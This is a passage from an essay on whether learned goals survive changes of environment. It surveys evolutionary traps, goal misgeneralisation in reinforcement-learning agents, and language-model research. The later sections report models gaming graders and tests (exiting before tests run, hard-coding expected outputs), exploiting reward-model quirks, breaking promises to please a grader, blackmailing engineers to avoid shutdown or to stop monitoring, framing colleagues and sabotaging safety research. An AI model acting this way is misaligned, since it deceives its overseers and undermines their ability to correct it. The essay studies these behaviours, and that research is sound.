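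Greggor and colleagues argue in *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) that intelligence is a poor predictor of whether an animal will learn to escape a trap. To learn, an animal must notice the cue, respond, experience the outcome and connect it with the response. It can't learn from a mistake that kills it, and if it avoids something harmless or useful, it never finds out that it was wrong. A frog that lays her eggs in a pond and leaves won't see her tadpoles die when the pond dries up early. Lake sturgeon have a similar problem, since they spawn in response to temperature and the phase of the moon. *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk* links climate-driven changes in spawning to lower survival among their larvae.

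Learning can also lead an animal into a trap. Gannets learn to follow fishing boats for discarded fish, which are easy to get but poor food for their chicks. Animals can also mislead each other. *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* describes young reef fish that settle on dead coral, which they would otherwise rarely choose, because adults of their species already live there. People who judge what is worth pursuing by watching others could make a similar mistake.

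Animals do better when the harm is quick, unpleasant and survivable. Thompson and Portugal, in *Don't You Know That I'm Toxic?*, found that wild birds learned to avoid a familiar kind of prey after it became toxic. Conservationists who set traps for pests have to prevent this kind of learning, as well as rapid evolution, and Robertson (2017) discusses how to do so. Faunalytics' *Managing Wildlife Through ‘Evolutionary Traps’* summarises a meta-analysis of 27 studies in which deliberate traps reduced populations, usually by a large amount. Evolution may eventually correct a drive even if learning can't, but *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks under artificial light at night* reports little evidence so far that animals have evolved in response to artificial light.

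We can't estimate from this research how often drives fail. Biologists study traps because something has gone wrong, and they seldom write papers about drives that kept working.

### Care for children and curiosity

Care for children seems as adaptable as status-seeking, because parents now pay for piano lessons and vaccinations, which didn't exist when the drive evolved. But adoption shows that this care isn't aimed at spreading a parent's own genes, since adoptive parents usually love a child they know is unrelated to them. Reed warblers use several cues to reject cuckoo eggs, but once a cuckoo chick hatches, they will feed it even when it has grown much bigger than they are.

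The Taiwanese registers also cast doubt on the idea that an evolved drive attaches every mother to the child she bears. Science News' *Mother and Child Disunion* reports that 3,046 women in northern Taiwan had given up most of their 6,201 daughters by the time the girls were one, and as many as 80 to 90 per cent by the time they were 15. Wolf thinks the women did so willingly, because adults there considered daughters useless. Many of them nursed an adopted girl instead. Perhaps attachment grows mainly through daily care, so mothers who gave their babies away early felt less of it. Poverty and custom may also have led mothers to give up daughters they were attached to.

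Curiosity is a better candidate for a broad aim that carried over to new environments. People investigate distant galaxies, dead languages and almost anything else they don't yet know about. In 2009, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka found that monkeys waiting for a large or small drink of water preferred to see a symbol that told them which it would be, even though knowing didn't change what they got. If curiosity evolved because information was useful, the monkeys were pursuing the proxy, information, even when it didn't serve the target, usefulness. A person who stays up late reading celebrity news may be doing the same. Curiosity can be this general because a brain can register its own surprise or uncertainty about any subject, much as the simulated worm-hunter in Singh and colleagues' experiment needed only a record of its own recent actions.

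### Cues, learning and feedback

These cases suggest that a drive keeps leading an animal to its target after the environment changes if the drive relies on several cues, the animal can learn, and the target itself provides feedback.

| Drive and probable target | Main cues | Environment shift | Later feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incest avoidance: genetic relatives | Mother caring for the newborn; years together | Families raise unrelated children together | None about relatedness | Weaker attraction to some non-relatives |
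| Hunger for sugar in mice: energy | Sweet taste | Artificial sweetener | Glucose in the gut | Mice switch to sugar within two days |
| Mating in jewel beetles: females | Probably colour and reflections | Beer bottles | Apparently none | Males stay on the bottle |
| Human sexual attraction: fertile partners | Appearance and behaviour | Contraception; known infertility | A partner's response, but little about fertility | Attraction seems to persist |
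| Care for children: one's own offspring | Infant features; daily contact | Adoption by strangers | The child's response, but nothing about relatedness | Parents love adopted children |
| Curiosity: useful information | Novelty and uncertainty | Unlimited news and entertainment | Whether the question has an answer, less often whether it was useful | Science, and also idle browsing |
| Status-seeking: respect | Approval and deference | Forums, games and chatbots | How people later treat the person | People adapt to new groups but enjoy empty praise |

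The number of cues seems to matter less than whether the same change affects them all. Suppose a change in the environment has a 20 per cent chance of making each of three cues misleading. If the cues fail independently, all three will mislead the animal only 0.8 per cent of the time, but if they always fail together, all three will mislead it 20 per cent of the time. The brain uses at least two cues to identify siblings, but a family that adopts a baby can supply both at once. Sterelny's argument that animals combine cues to resist deception therefore needs the extra condition that the cues are hard to fake together.

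The ability to learn doesn't help by itself either, as the gannets show. It helps if the animal gets feedback later in the sequence on whether it was right. Lieberman and colleagues point out that nobody could learn from experience which cues indicate kinship, because that would require already knowing who is related to whom. The frog and the sturgeon also lack this feedback, but the mouse gets it within hours.

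But the feedback in these cases never comes from the target itself. The mouse's gut detects a kind of molecule, so it responds even to the unusable glucose. More accurately, learning can correct an early cue only by comparing it with a later one for which the animal has an inborn detector. The animal then pursues whatever activates the last such detector, which may still differ from what selection favoured.

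On this account, status-seeking resembles the mouse's hunger more than the beetle's lust. Someone who joins a new forum can learn from other people's responses which remarks earn respect, and she can learn to ignore a flatterer who never helps her. If Byrnes is right, the last detector responds when other people seem pleased, and a chatbot that always seems pleased with her would be the equivalent of the unusable glucose. If people also react innately to later signs of respect, such as help in a crisis, they should gradually tire of a chatbot that provides none.

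Curiosity fits the explanation poorly. It carried over to almost every subject, even though people often get no feedback on whether what they learn is useful. Perhaps it lasted because its cue is inside the brain, so changes in the outside world can't easily separate that cue from learning. This is plausible, but it adds a fourth condition to the explanation just to account for one case.

The results also depend on how we describe each drive's target. If the target of incest avoidance is to avoid sex with childhood companions, it worked in Taiwan, and if the target of parental care is to help whichever child one is raising, adoption is a success. Tyre raised the same difficulty about status. In the table, most drives are judged by what selection favoured, but status-seeking is judged by whether people gain respect, which is an easier standard. Status-seeking has had mixed results when judged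 by descendants, as the others are.

The examples may also have been chosen to suit the theory. The table has only seven drives, although three yes-or-no conditions allow eight combinations, and several of the drives are famous because they fail so strikingly. A fairer test would start with a list of drives compiled for another purpose, such as the motives in the 42-country survey. Two groups of researchers could first agree on a target for each drive. One group would then rate the drive's cues, learning and feedback without considering how it has fared, and the other would judge how well it still reaches the target.

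## What do agents trained by reinforcement learning pursue in new environments?

Researchers can't rerun human evolution with a different reward to see which drives result, but they can run a similar experiment with artificial agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent (here usually a neural network playing a simple game) tries actions, and training makes the ones that led to more reward more likely. After millions of steps, researchers stop adjusting the network and put the agent in a new environment.

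In these experiments, unlike in studies of status, researchers specify the target in advance, as a reward function, and can create any situation they need to tell possible targets apart. But the agents are far simpler than people, and nearly all their targets are objects or places.

### The coin and the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels and rewarded it only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and usually ignored the coin.

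Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained system stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from incompetence by asking whether a goal-seeking agent or a fixed set of reactions better explains the path the system takes. In a test on a simple grid, their method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a direct path to the wrong place came from a goal-seeking agent, compared with 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random.

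"Get the coin", "reach the end wall" and "move right" all fit the agent's behaviour in training. To distinguish the last two, the researchers made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. "Move right" therefore describes its behaviour best. But the system also contained a critic, which estimates future reward to guide the training of the part that acts. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no detectable difference to them. No single goal therefore describes both parts, even in this small system.

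Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes an agent that came to pursue the coin by continuing to learn in levels where the coin had been moved, without any information about reward in those levels.

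Agents can also keep pursuing something that was only a means to reward in training. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was valuable. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys that showed how many it was carrying. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. These results bear on the objection that people seek status only for the influence it brings, because what begins as a means can become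 attractive in itself.

Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next. An expert that took the correct route was present part of the time, so the agent learned to follow it and remember the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following and did far worse than one that moved at random. It could observe its recent rewards, which were now negative, so it had the information it needed to change course.

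Langosco and colleagues suggest two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough for the agent to become competent, and some proxy must be correlated with the goal in training but not later. They expect an agent to learn the proxy when it is simpler than the goal or brings more frequent feedback. These conditions are easy to meet, but the experiments don't show how often the problem occurs. Shah and colleagues point out that they deliberately designed many of their examples to produce the problem, though not the one in which the agent followed the anti-expert.

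### Defining the shift

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the kind of environment shift that causes goal misgeneralization. Let V(π, θ) be the average total reward that a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, earns in level θ under the true goal.

- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal.
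- A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy π that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible reward, so that max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ) > C, where the maximum is over all policies π′.
- A *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift* occurs when a share α of training levels and a larger share β of later levels are C-distinguishing, and all the others are non-distinguishing.

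The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. For a taste for sweetness, α was probably tiny, because hardly any sweet food in the ancestral environment lacked energy. On a shelf of diet drinks, β is nearly 1.

Suppose that 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing, and that a proxy-seeker scores 1 in all the others and 0 in these. It averages 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 in training. If 95 per cent of later levels are distinguishing, its average falls to 0.05. Now compare it with an agent that pursues the true goal slightly clumsily and scores 0.98 everywhere:

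| | Average in training | Average later | Largest shortfall in any level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy-seeker | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Clumsy seeker of the true goal | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Training that selects for the highest average reward would favor the proxy-seeker. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If training guarantees only a policy within ε of the best average, and α is no larger than ε, then some policy that meets this guarantee pursues the proxy perfectly after the shift and falls more than βC short of the best true reward. Training could therefore produce such a policy, but whether it does depends on what is easier for the network to learn.

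### Training for the worst case

The last column of the table suggests a remedy called minimax regret. A policy's regret in a level is the best possible reward there minus the reward the policy earns. Instead of maximising the average reward, the designer can look for the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In practice, a second program, the adversary, keeps choosing levels where the agent's regret is high. If the agent ignores the cheese and runs to the corner of a maze, the adversary chooses more mazes with the cheese elsewhere, until running to the corner no longer earns much reward.

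Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works in the ideal case. An agent that can see which level it is in could in principle act perfectly in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level and in any mixture of levels, including those it meets after the shift.

The researchers tested the idea in three grid games, varying the share of training levels that distinguished the goal from the proxy from 0.001 to 10 per cent. In one game, the cheese was usually in the corner of a maze. In another, it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of keys and chests. With ordinary training, the agents pursued the proxy unless about 10 per cent of levels were distinguishing, or about 1 per cent in the dish game. In the corner game, every regret-based method succeeded at 1 per cent. The best adversary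 could alter levels as well as select them, and the researchers gave it the exact highest possible score for each level. Training with this adversary succeeded in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

The method worked less well when the adversary didn't have the exact best possible score for a level and had to estimate it from the highest score the agent had ever achieved there. In mazes with ten keys and only three chests, the agent seldom did well by chance, so the estimates were too low and the agent's regret looked smaller than it was. The adversary then neglected the levels it should have chosen, and the most flexible version of the method did worse than ordinary training. Most versions also failed when distinguishing levels were rare enough, because an adversary can't select a level it never encounters. An adversary that could create such levels by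 altering others could still succeed when there were none to start with.

The proof also assumes that designers can produce every relevant kind of level and reward the agent correctly in each. This is easy when the goal is to find cheese in a game, but much harder outside the laboratory. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns to arrange a woman's social life when she always meets her friends in restaurants. During a pandemic, it keeps booking tables even though she would prefer a video call. To prevent this, its designers would have needed to think of a pandemic beforehand or have an adversary that could invent one.

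### Choosing between coloured shapes

Moving a coin tests one proxy against one goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured whole sets of preferences and studied how they depended on training. Each agent searched 8-by-8 mazes for an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it.

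The goals came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), and the researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then trained copies of these agents on a second goal, always red or black, which produced another 96 agents. Another 190 agents went through training sequences in which some mazes also held a worthless distractor. Each stage lasted three million steps.

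Each test maze contained two objects of different kinds. Brown and Young added the colour green and two new shapes, so there were 24 kinds of object and 276 test environments, one for each pair. They tested each agent in 100 mazes per pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

They then checked whether an agent's choices fitted a single ranking, using the Elo system that rates chess players. Each object gets a score V, and the agent should choose A over B with probability

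P = 1 / (1 + 10^((V_B − V_A)/400)),

so a lead of 200 points means a probability of about 76 per cent. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted which object it reached more often in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties. Nothing in training required this consistency. An agent could have preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses.

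The agents therefore had coherent preferences in new situations. But simple behavior can also be coherent, since the choices of an insect that always flew to the brighter of two lamps would fit a single ranking. It is more informative to ask what the agents' ranking depended on.

Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite. Their agent, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. The results probably differ because salience depends on the particular features and the network. Even among Brown and Young's agents, the one trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, while the one trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds.

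Agents also kept some preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds, although they no longer brought any reward. When two goals shared a feature, the first could also interfere with learning the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the final preferences considerably.

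### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. They represent an agent's preferences by ten hidden numbers, one for each colour or shape, and simulate how training changes those numbers instead of modelling the 4.8 million adjustable numbers in each network. An object's value v is the sum of the hidden numbers for its colour and shape. If the object is alone in a maze, the simulated agent reaches it with probability e^v / (1 + e^v).

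If a stage of training on a goal g lasts long enough, the simulation raises the value of g to a fixed level, 1/τ. The value of any other object x changes by

Δv(x) = [k(x, g) / k(g, g)] × (1/τ − v(g)).

Here v(g) is the goal's value before that stage, and k measures how similarly the network represents two objects, giving more weight to salient features. The agent therefore learns only enough to make up the shortfall in the goal's value, and other objects gain value in proportion to their similarity to the goal.

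For example, suppose that all features are equally salient, that k counts shared features and that 1/τ is 2. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross is then already worth 1 because it is red, so training on it adds only 1 more, split equally between red and cross. The agent ends up valuing red at 1.5, diamond at 1 and cross at 0.5. If it had trained only on the red cross, red and cross would each have been worth 1. As in the experiments, the old preference for diamonds persists, red gains value, and the cross gains less than it otherwise would have.

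The two agents trained on a single red object differ because some features are more salient than others. The model's fitted strengths are about 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond. Training on a red cross therefore gives about two thirds of the value to its shape, while training on a red diamond gives slightly more than half to its colour.

The model used the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents and correctly identified the favoured object in 87.7 per cent of clear-cut cases. The figure was 79.0 per cent when Brown and Young left out the runs that reached neither object. The model's error was almost the same for training sequences they had held back from the fitting. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the two-stage agents much better than chance.

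Including the order of training improves the model only a little. A version that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well as the full model, though a version that considered only the last goal had an error about a third larger, so earlier goals clearly matter. Brown and Young also used just one kind of network, one training algorithm and one run of each training sequence. The model assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its parts, which suits coloured shapes but would suit respect less well, since the same laugh can show respect after a joke and contempt after a speech.

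### Looking for a goal inside the network

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation requires an agent's behaviour to fit a goal, but does not require the agent to represent that goal. Other researchers have looked inside small networks for anything that corresponds to the goal.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always near the top right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, the agent reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. The researchers could predict its choice correctly 82.4 per cent of the time from three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork. The straight-line distance mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps, so seeing cheese nearby seems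 to have drawn the agent towards it. The agent had at least two goals, and the situation influenced which one it pursued.

In one layer of the network, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activation values often sent the agent to a place with no cheese, though this worked poorly for places far from the agent's usual route. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more effectively, so other parts of the network must track it too. The same agent often ignored cheese that was far away, which shows that a network can represent the intended target without reliably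 pursuing it.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The agent had no explicit world model built in, but the researchers could use a simple probe to predict from its internal activity which way it would later push a box from each square. The agent extended its routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares, and replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. By altering these representations, the researchers could make the agent carry out a different plan. This is good evidence that the agent planned, but its plans were still for getting boxes onto marked squares.

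Subgoals can also become partly readable in a network trained without labels for them. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a network trained on records of goal-directed behaviour in a grid world. A probe's accuracy at identifying the current subgoal rose from 30 per cent to about 50 per cent around the middle of the network.

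*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that goals may have no fixed form for a probe to find. The researchers trained up to 1,000 very simple networks on one of two tasks, then tried and failed to tell from the networks' weights which task each had learned. They concluded that many different networks can realise the same goal. This is a serious problem for finding goals by inspecting weights, but less of a problem for Mini and colleagues, who watched one network's activity as the cheese moved and then intervened on it. Still, finding a cheese channel in one agent may not help to find it in another. Turner described a similar difficulty for genes and learned concepts.

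Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, trains agents whose policies are decision trees, sets of if-then rules that people can read. The thesis uses them in a case study on detecting goal misgeneralisation. A researcher can check directly whether any rule depends on where the goal is.

### Were any of these goals abstract?

Most of these agents pursued something they could identify by its appearance or position, such as a key, a cross or the right-hand side of a level. Their aims persisted when the environment changed, as a taste for sweetness did. Even when Brown and Young introduced green objects, an agent trained on red crosses could approach a green cross because its shape was familiar. These results provide evidence about which sensory cues agents follow when several predict reward, but little evidence about whether training can make an agent pursue a concept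 that has no typical appearance.

The agent that followed the anti-expert comes closest to pursuing an abstract goal. "Go where the guide goes" describes a relationship rather than a fixed place, and the agent kept doing this even when the guide's choices were quite unlike those in training. However, its training had included an extra task of predicting the guide's position, so it may simply have been tracking one well-marked object. It did not learn the more abstract goal of following whoever knew the way, which would have served it better.

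To model status more closely, researchers could reward an agent when other agents chose to follow it. The way to attract followers would vary by level, such as finding food in one and opening doors in another. Researchers could then test the agent in levels where attracting followers required something absent from training. If the agent watched whom the others followed, worked out what was now required and did it, its aim would have survived in roughly the sense Tyre intends. If it kept opening doors when this no longer attracted followers, it would be making the same mistake as the CoinRun agent.

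A small network might fail this test just because it has no concept of being followed for training to attach a goal to. Most of the networks in these experiments started with random settings and learned only about their own game. Language models learn many concepts, including respect, before anyone rewards them for pursuing a goal.

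## Do language models learn abstract goals that hold in new situations?

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of books, web pages and conversations. Nobody rewards it for being honest or liked during this stage, called pre-training. But representing honesty helps it predict what a character will say when a friend catches him lying, so pre-training tends to produce such representations. Developers then train the model towards goals. They may fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of sample answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's own answers.

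Unlike the maze agents, a language model already has a concept of approval before anyone rewards it for answers people approve of, so training only has to connect its behaviour to that concept. The training algorithm strengthens whatever connections led to the reward, so nobody needs to know where in the network the concept is. But developers can't directly choose which concept the behaviour becomes connected to. An answer that earns a high score may be true, polite, confident and what the user hoped to hear, and the model's behaviour could come to depend on any of these.

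### Pleasing the scorer

Developers often train chatbots with a scoring model, a second network that predicts how much people will like an answer, and scoring models have quirks. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately gave a language model the abstract and undesirable goal of exploiting such quirks. They invented a list of quirks, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate where it doesn't belong, and trained the model to exploit most of them. The model also exploited quirks that they had left out of its training.

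Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with the openly available model Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents that described 52 quirks of scoring models. Then they trained it on pairs of answers to favour the answer that exploited many quirks over the one that exploited few. The pairs covered 46 quirks. The researchers held out five others by removing every pair to which any of those five was relevant. They tested the model on five trained quirks and the five held-out ones, with 100 prompts for each quirk. Training on the pairs made the model exploit both groups of quirks more often.

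If the model had learned only 46 separate habits, the five held-out quirks should not have become more common. It seems to have combined what it had read about scoring models with a more general aim. That aim may be to do whatever scoring models rate highly. But the documents described all 52 quirks, so the model may instead have learned to do the odd things described there, regardless of how they are rated. These two aims would lead to different behavior if the model later read that scoring models had stopped giving high ratings to recipes with chocolate. A model that aimed for high ratings would then leave chocolate out of its next recipe.

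Sheshadri and colleagues also found an internal feature (a recurring pattern of activity) that was active when the model added a country's population in brackets, recommended a film or urged users to vote. The same feature was active when the model read the documents about quirks. This suggests the habits share a mechanism. However, the feature also responds to chemistry terms, and its activity alone doesn't show that it causes the habits.

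Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, gave the replicated model an add-on that reviewed its answers honestly. Although the add-on's training examples contained none of the quirks, it flagged 96.6 per cent of the answers that exploited one, while an ordinary copy of Llama flagged 46.1 per cent. In one review, it wrote that "my reward model favors responses that mention country populations parenthetically". Someone who wanted to please a scorer would explain the answer this way, but the model's training documents contained the same explanation, so it may only have been repeating them.

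The training method also mattered. When Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned the model on high-scoring answers without low-scoring ones for comparison, it did not extend the behaviour to the held-out quirks. So a model can have the concept and be trained on text about all the quirks, yet learn only the behaviours in its fine-tuning examples. Perhaps the comparison with low-scoring answers makes it clearer what the high-scoring ones have in common.

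### Changing what the model believes about its grader

A better test changes the model's beliefs about what the grader likes and checks whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using two saved copies of OpenAI's o3, one from early and one from late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one version of each copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and another version on documents saying the reverse. Each version then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

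The early copy broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 per cent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late copy, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. Højmark and colleagues compare such rates on a scale that doesn't flatten out near 0 or 100 per cent. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates of promise-breaking under the two beliefs, the gap is

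ln[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂/(1 − R₂)].

This gives about 0.7 for the early copy and 4.2 for the late one. The belief about the grader therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early copy and by about 68 in the late one.

The documents say that the grader and the leadership want opposite things so that the model can't follow one on the assumption that the other agrees. In an earlier version of the test, the researchers told a model only that a fictional European law required a certain coding style. The model had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership, and it adopted the style because it reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law. The researchers also tried the method on models that they had trained to please a known authority, and the method identified the right authority in each case.

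Nobody has run a test this clean for human status. The late copy pursued whatever it believed the grader wanted, whether that was honesty, finished work or a particular style of quotation mark. A habit of pursuing one concrete form of success can't explain this. But the result doesn't show that the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake. It might have sought approval as a means to something else, as a person may seek respect for the influence that comes with it. Højmark and colleagues deliberately leave this open, and they limit their claims to the coding situations they tested.

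Training a model to cheat made it more sensitive to the grader's supposed preference. In gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, switching that preference shifted behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points before the researchers trained the model to cheat on tests, and by 86 points afterwards.

### From bad code to a bad character

Marks and colleagues chose the goal they wanted the model to learn. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also learn a broad tendency that nobody intended. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, to answer programming requests with code that had undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

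In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect, although a grader's score conveys far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues infer that the broad tendency is easy to specify because pre-training already produced something like it.

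To find out what that was, they compared the model's internal features before and after fine-tuning. The feature that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly was normally active in quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for the text that most activated similar features in other models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62 per cent of answers.

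These interventions are better evidence than the feature activity that accompanied the scorer's quirks, because they show that the features affect behaviour. They suggest that the model learned something like "answer as a bad character would", which is abstract but not quite a goal. Someone imitating a villain may recommend a bank robbery to one person and bad medicine to another without trying to bring about any particular outcome. Wang and colleagues also found that different training sets produced different mixtures of misbehaviour, and that none of the mixtures matched a single feature.

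The tendency can also depend on concrete cues in the prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, 20 per cent of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of answers were misaligned until the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python code, which raised the rate to 22.3 per cent.

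Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the misbehaviour they measured by fine-tuning a misaligned model on just 120 examples of secure code. But Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned misaligned models on 10,000 examples of good behaviour and could still bring the misbehaviour back with cues related to programming. The further training may have taught the models to misbehave only in certain contexts, rather than to stop misbehaving.

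Researchers still disagree about the cause, and some of the measurements are unreliable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model mainly because they differed in length from the bad ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that measured misalignment can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

### When cheating is permitted

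Training on insecure code is artificial, but models also learn to cheat during ordinary reinforcement learning. If a grader checks a program only by running tests, the model may learn to end the program before the tests begin, or to write code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned such cheats also misbehaved in other ways, including by sabotaging safety research. When models were told during training that the cheating was acceptable, they still cheated, but the other misconduct largely disappeared.

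*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) replicated both findings with Llama 3.3 70B and 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. They also became more willing to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, or to frame a human colleague so that their employer would expand its use of AI. Models whose instructions had called the cheating "aligned behavior" scored about as well on the blackmail and framing tests as models that had never learned to cheat.

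The rewarded action was the same in both cases. If the model had learned only a sequence of programming steps, a sentence about permission should not have affected whether it later framed a colleague. What it carried over to new situations seems to have depended on what the action meant. Similarly, a boy who learns to deceive his teacher may also have learned to deceive his parents, but a boy who learns to bluff at poker has not.

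Teaching a model in advance that cheating is useful did not prevent misalignment. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model then spoke favourably of cheating and defended this view when challenged. But after it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. It scored between 0.37 and 0.55 in separate runs, while those models scored between 0.25 and 0.36. A model's stated opinion of an action is therefore a poor guide to what it will learn from being rewarded for it.

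Other attempts at replication gave mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. After one version of the training, a small model framed a colleague in 65 per cent of tests, but repeating the same training gave 39 per cent. In another version, the largest model hardly changed. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from calling the cheating acceptable. Where permission does help, it may hide the tendency to behave badly rather than remove it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) studied the method with insecure code and found that instructions such as "You are evil" easily brought the bad behaviour out again.

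### Teaching principles

Developers want good behaviour to generalise as readily as bad behaviour seems to. In tests set in a fictional company, Anthropic had found that some models would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to correct this. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on examples of good behaviour reduced the blackmail rate from 22 to 15 per cent, and adding the model's ethical reasoning to the same examples reduced it to 3 per cent.

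The most relevant result comes from training examples that looked quite unlike the test. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice, so the model's own survival wasn't at stake. Training on about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens that closely imitated the test. A model that had learned only "don't blackmail engineers" could not have benefited from the advice, so these examples may have strengthened something more general, such as respect for rules and for other people.

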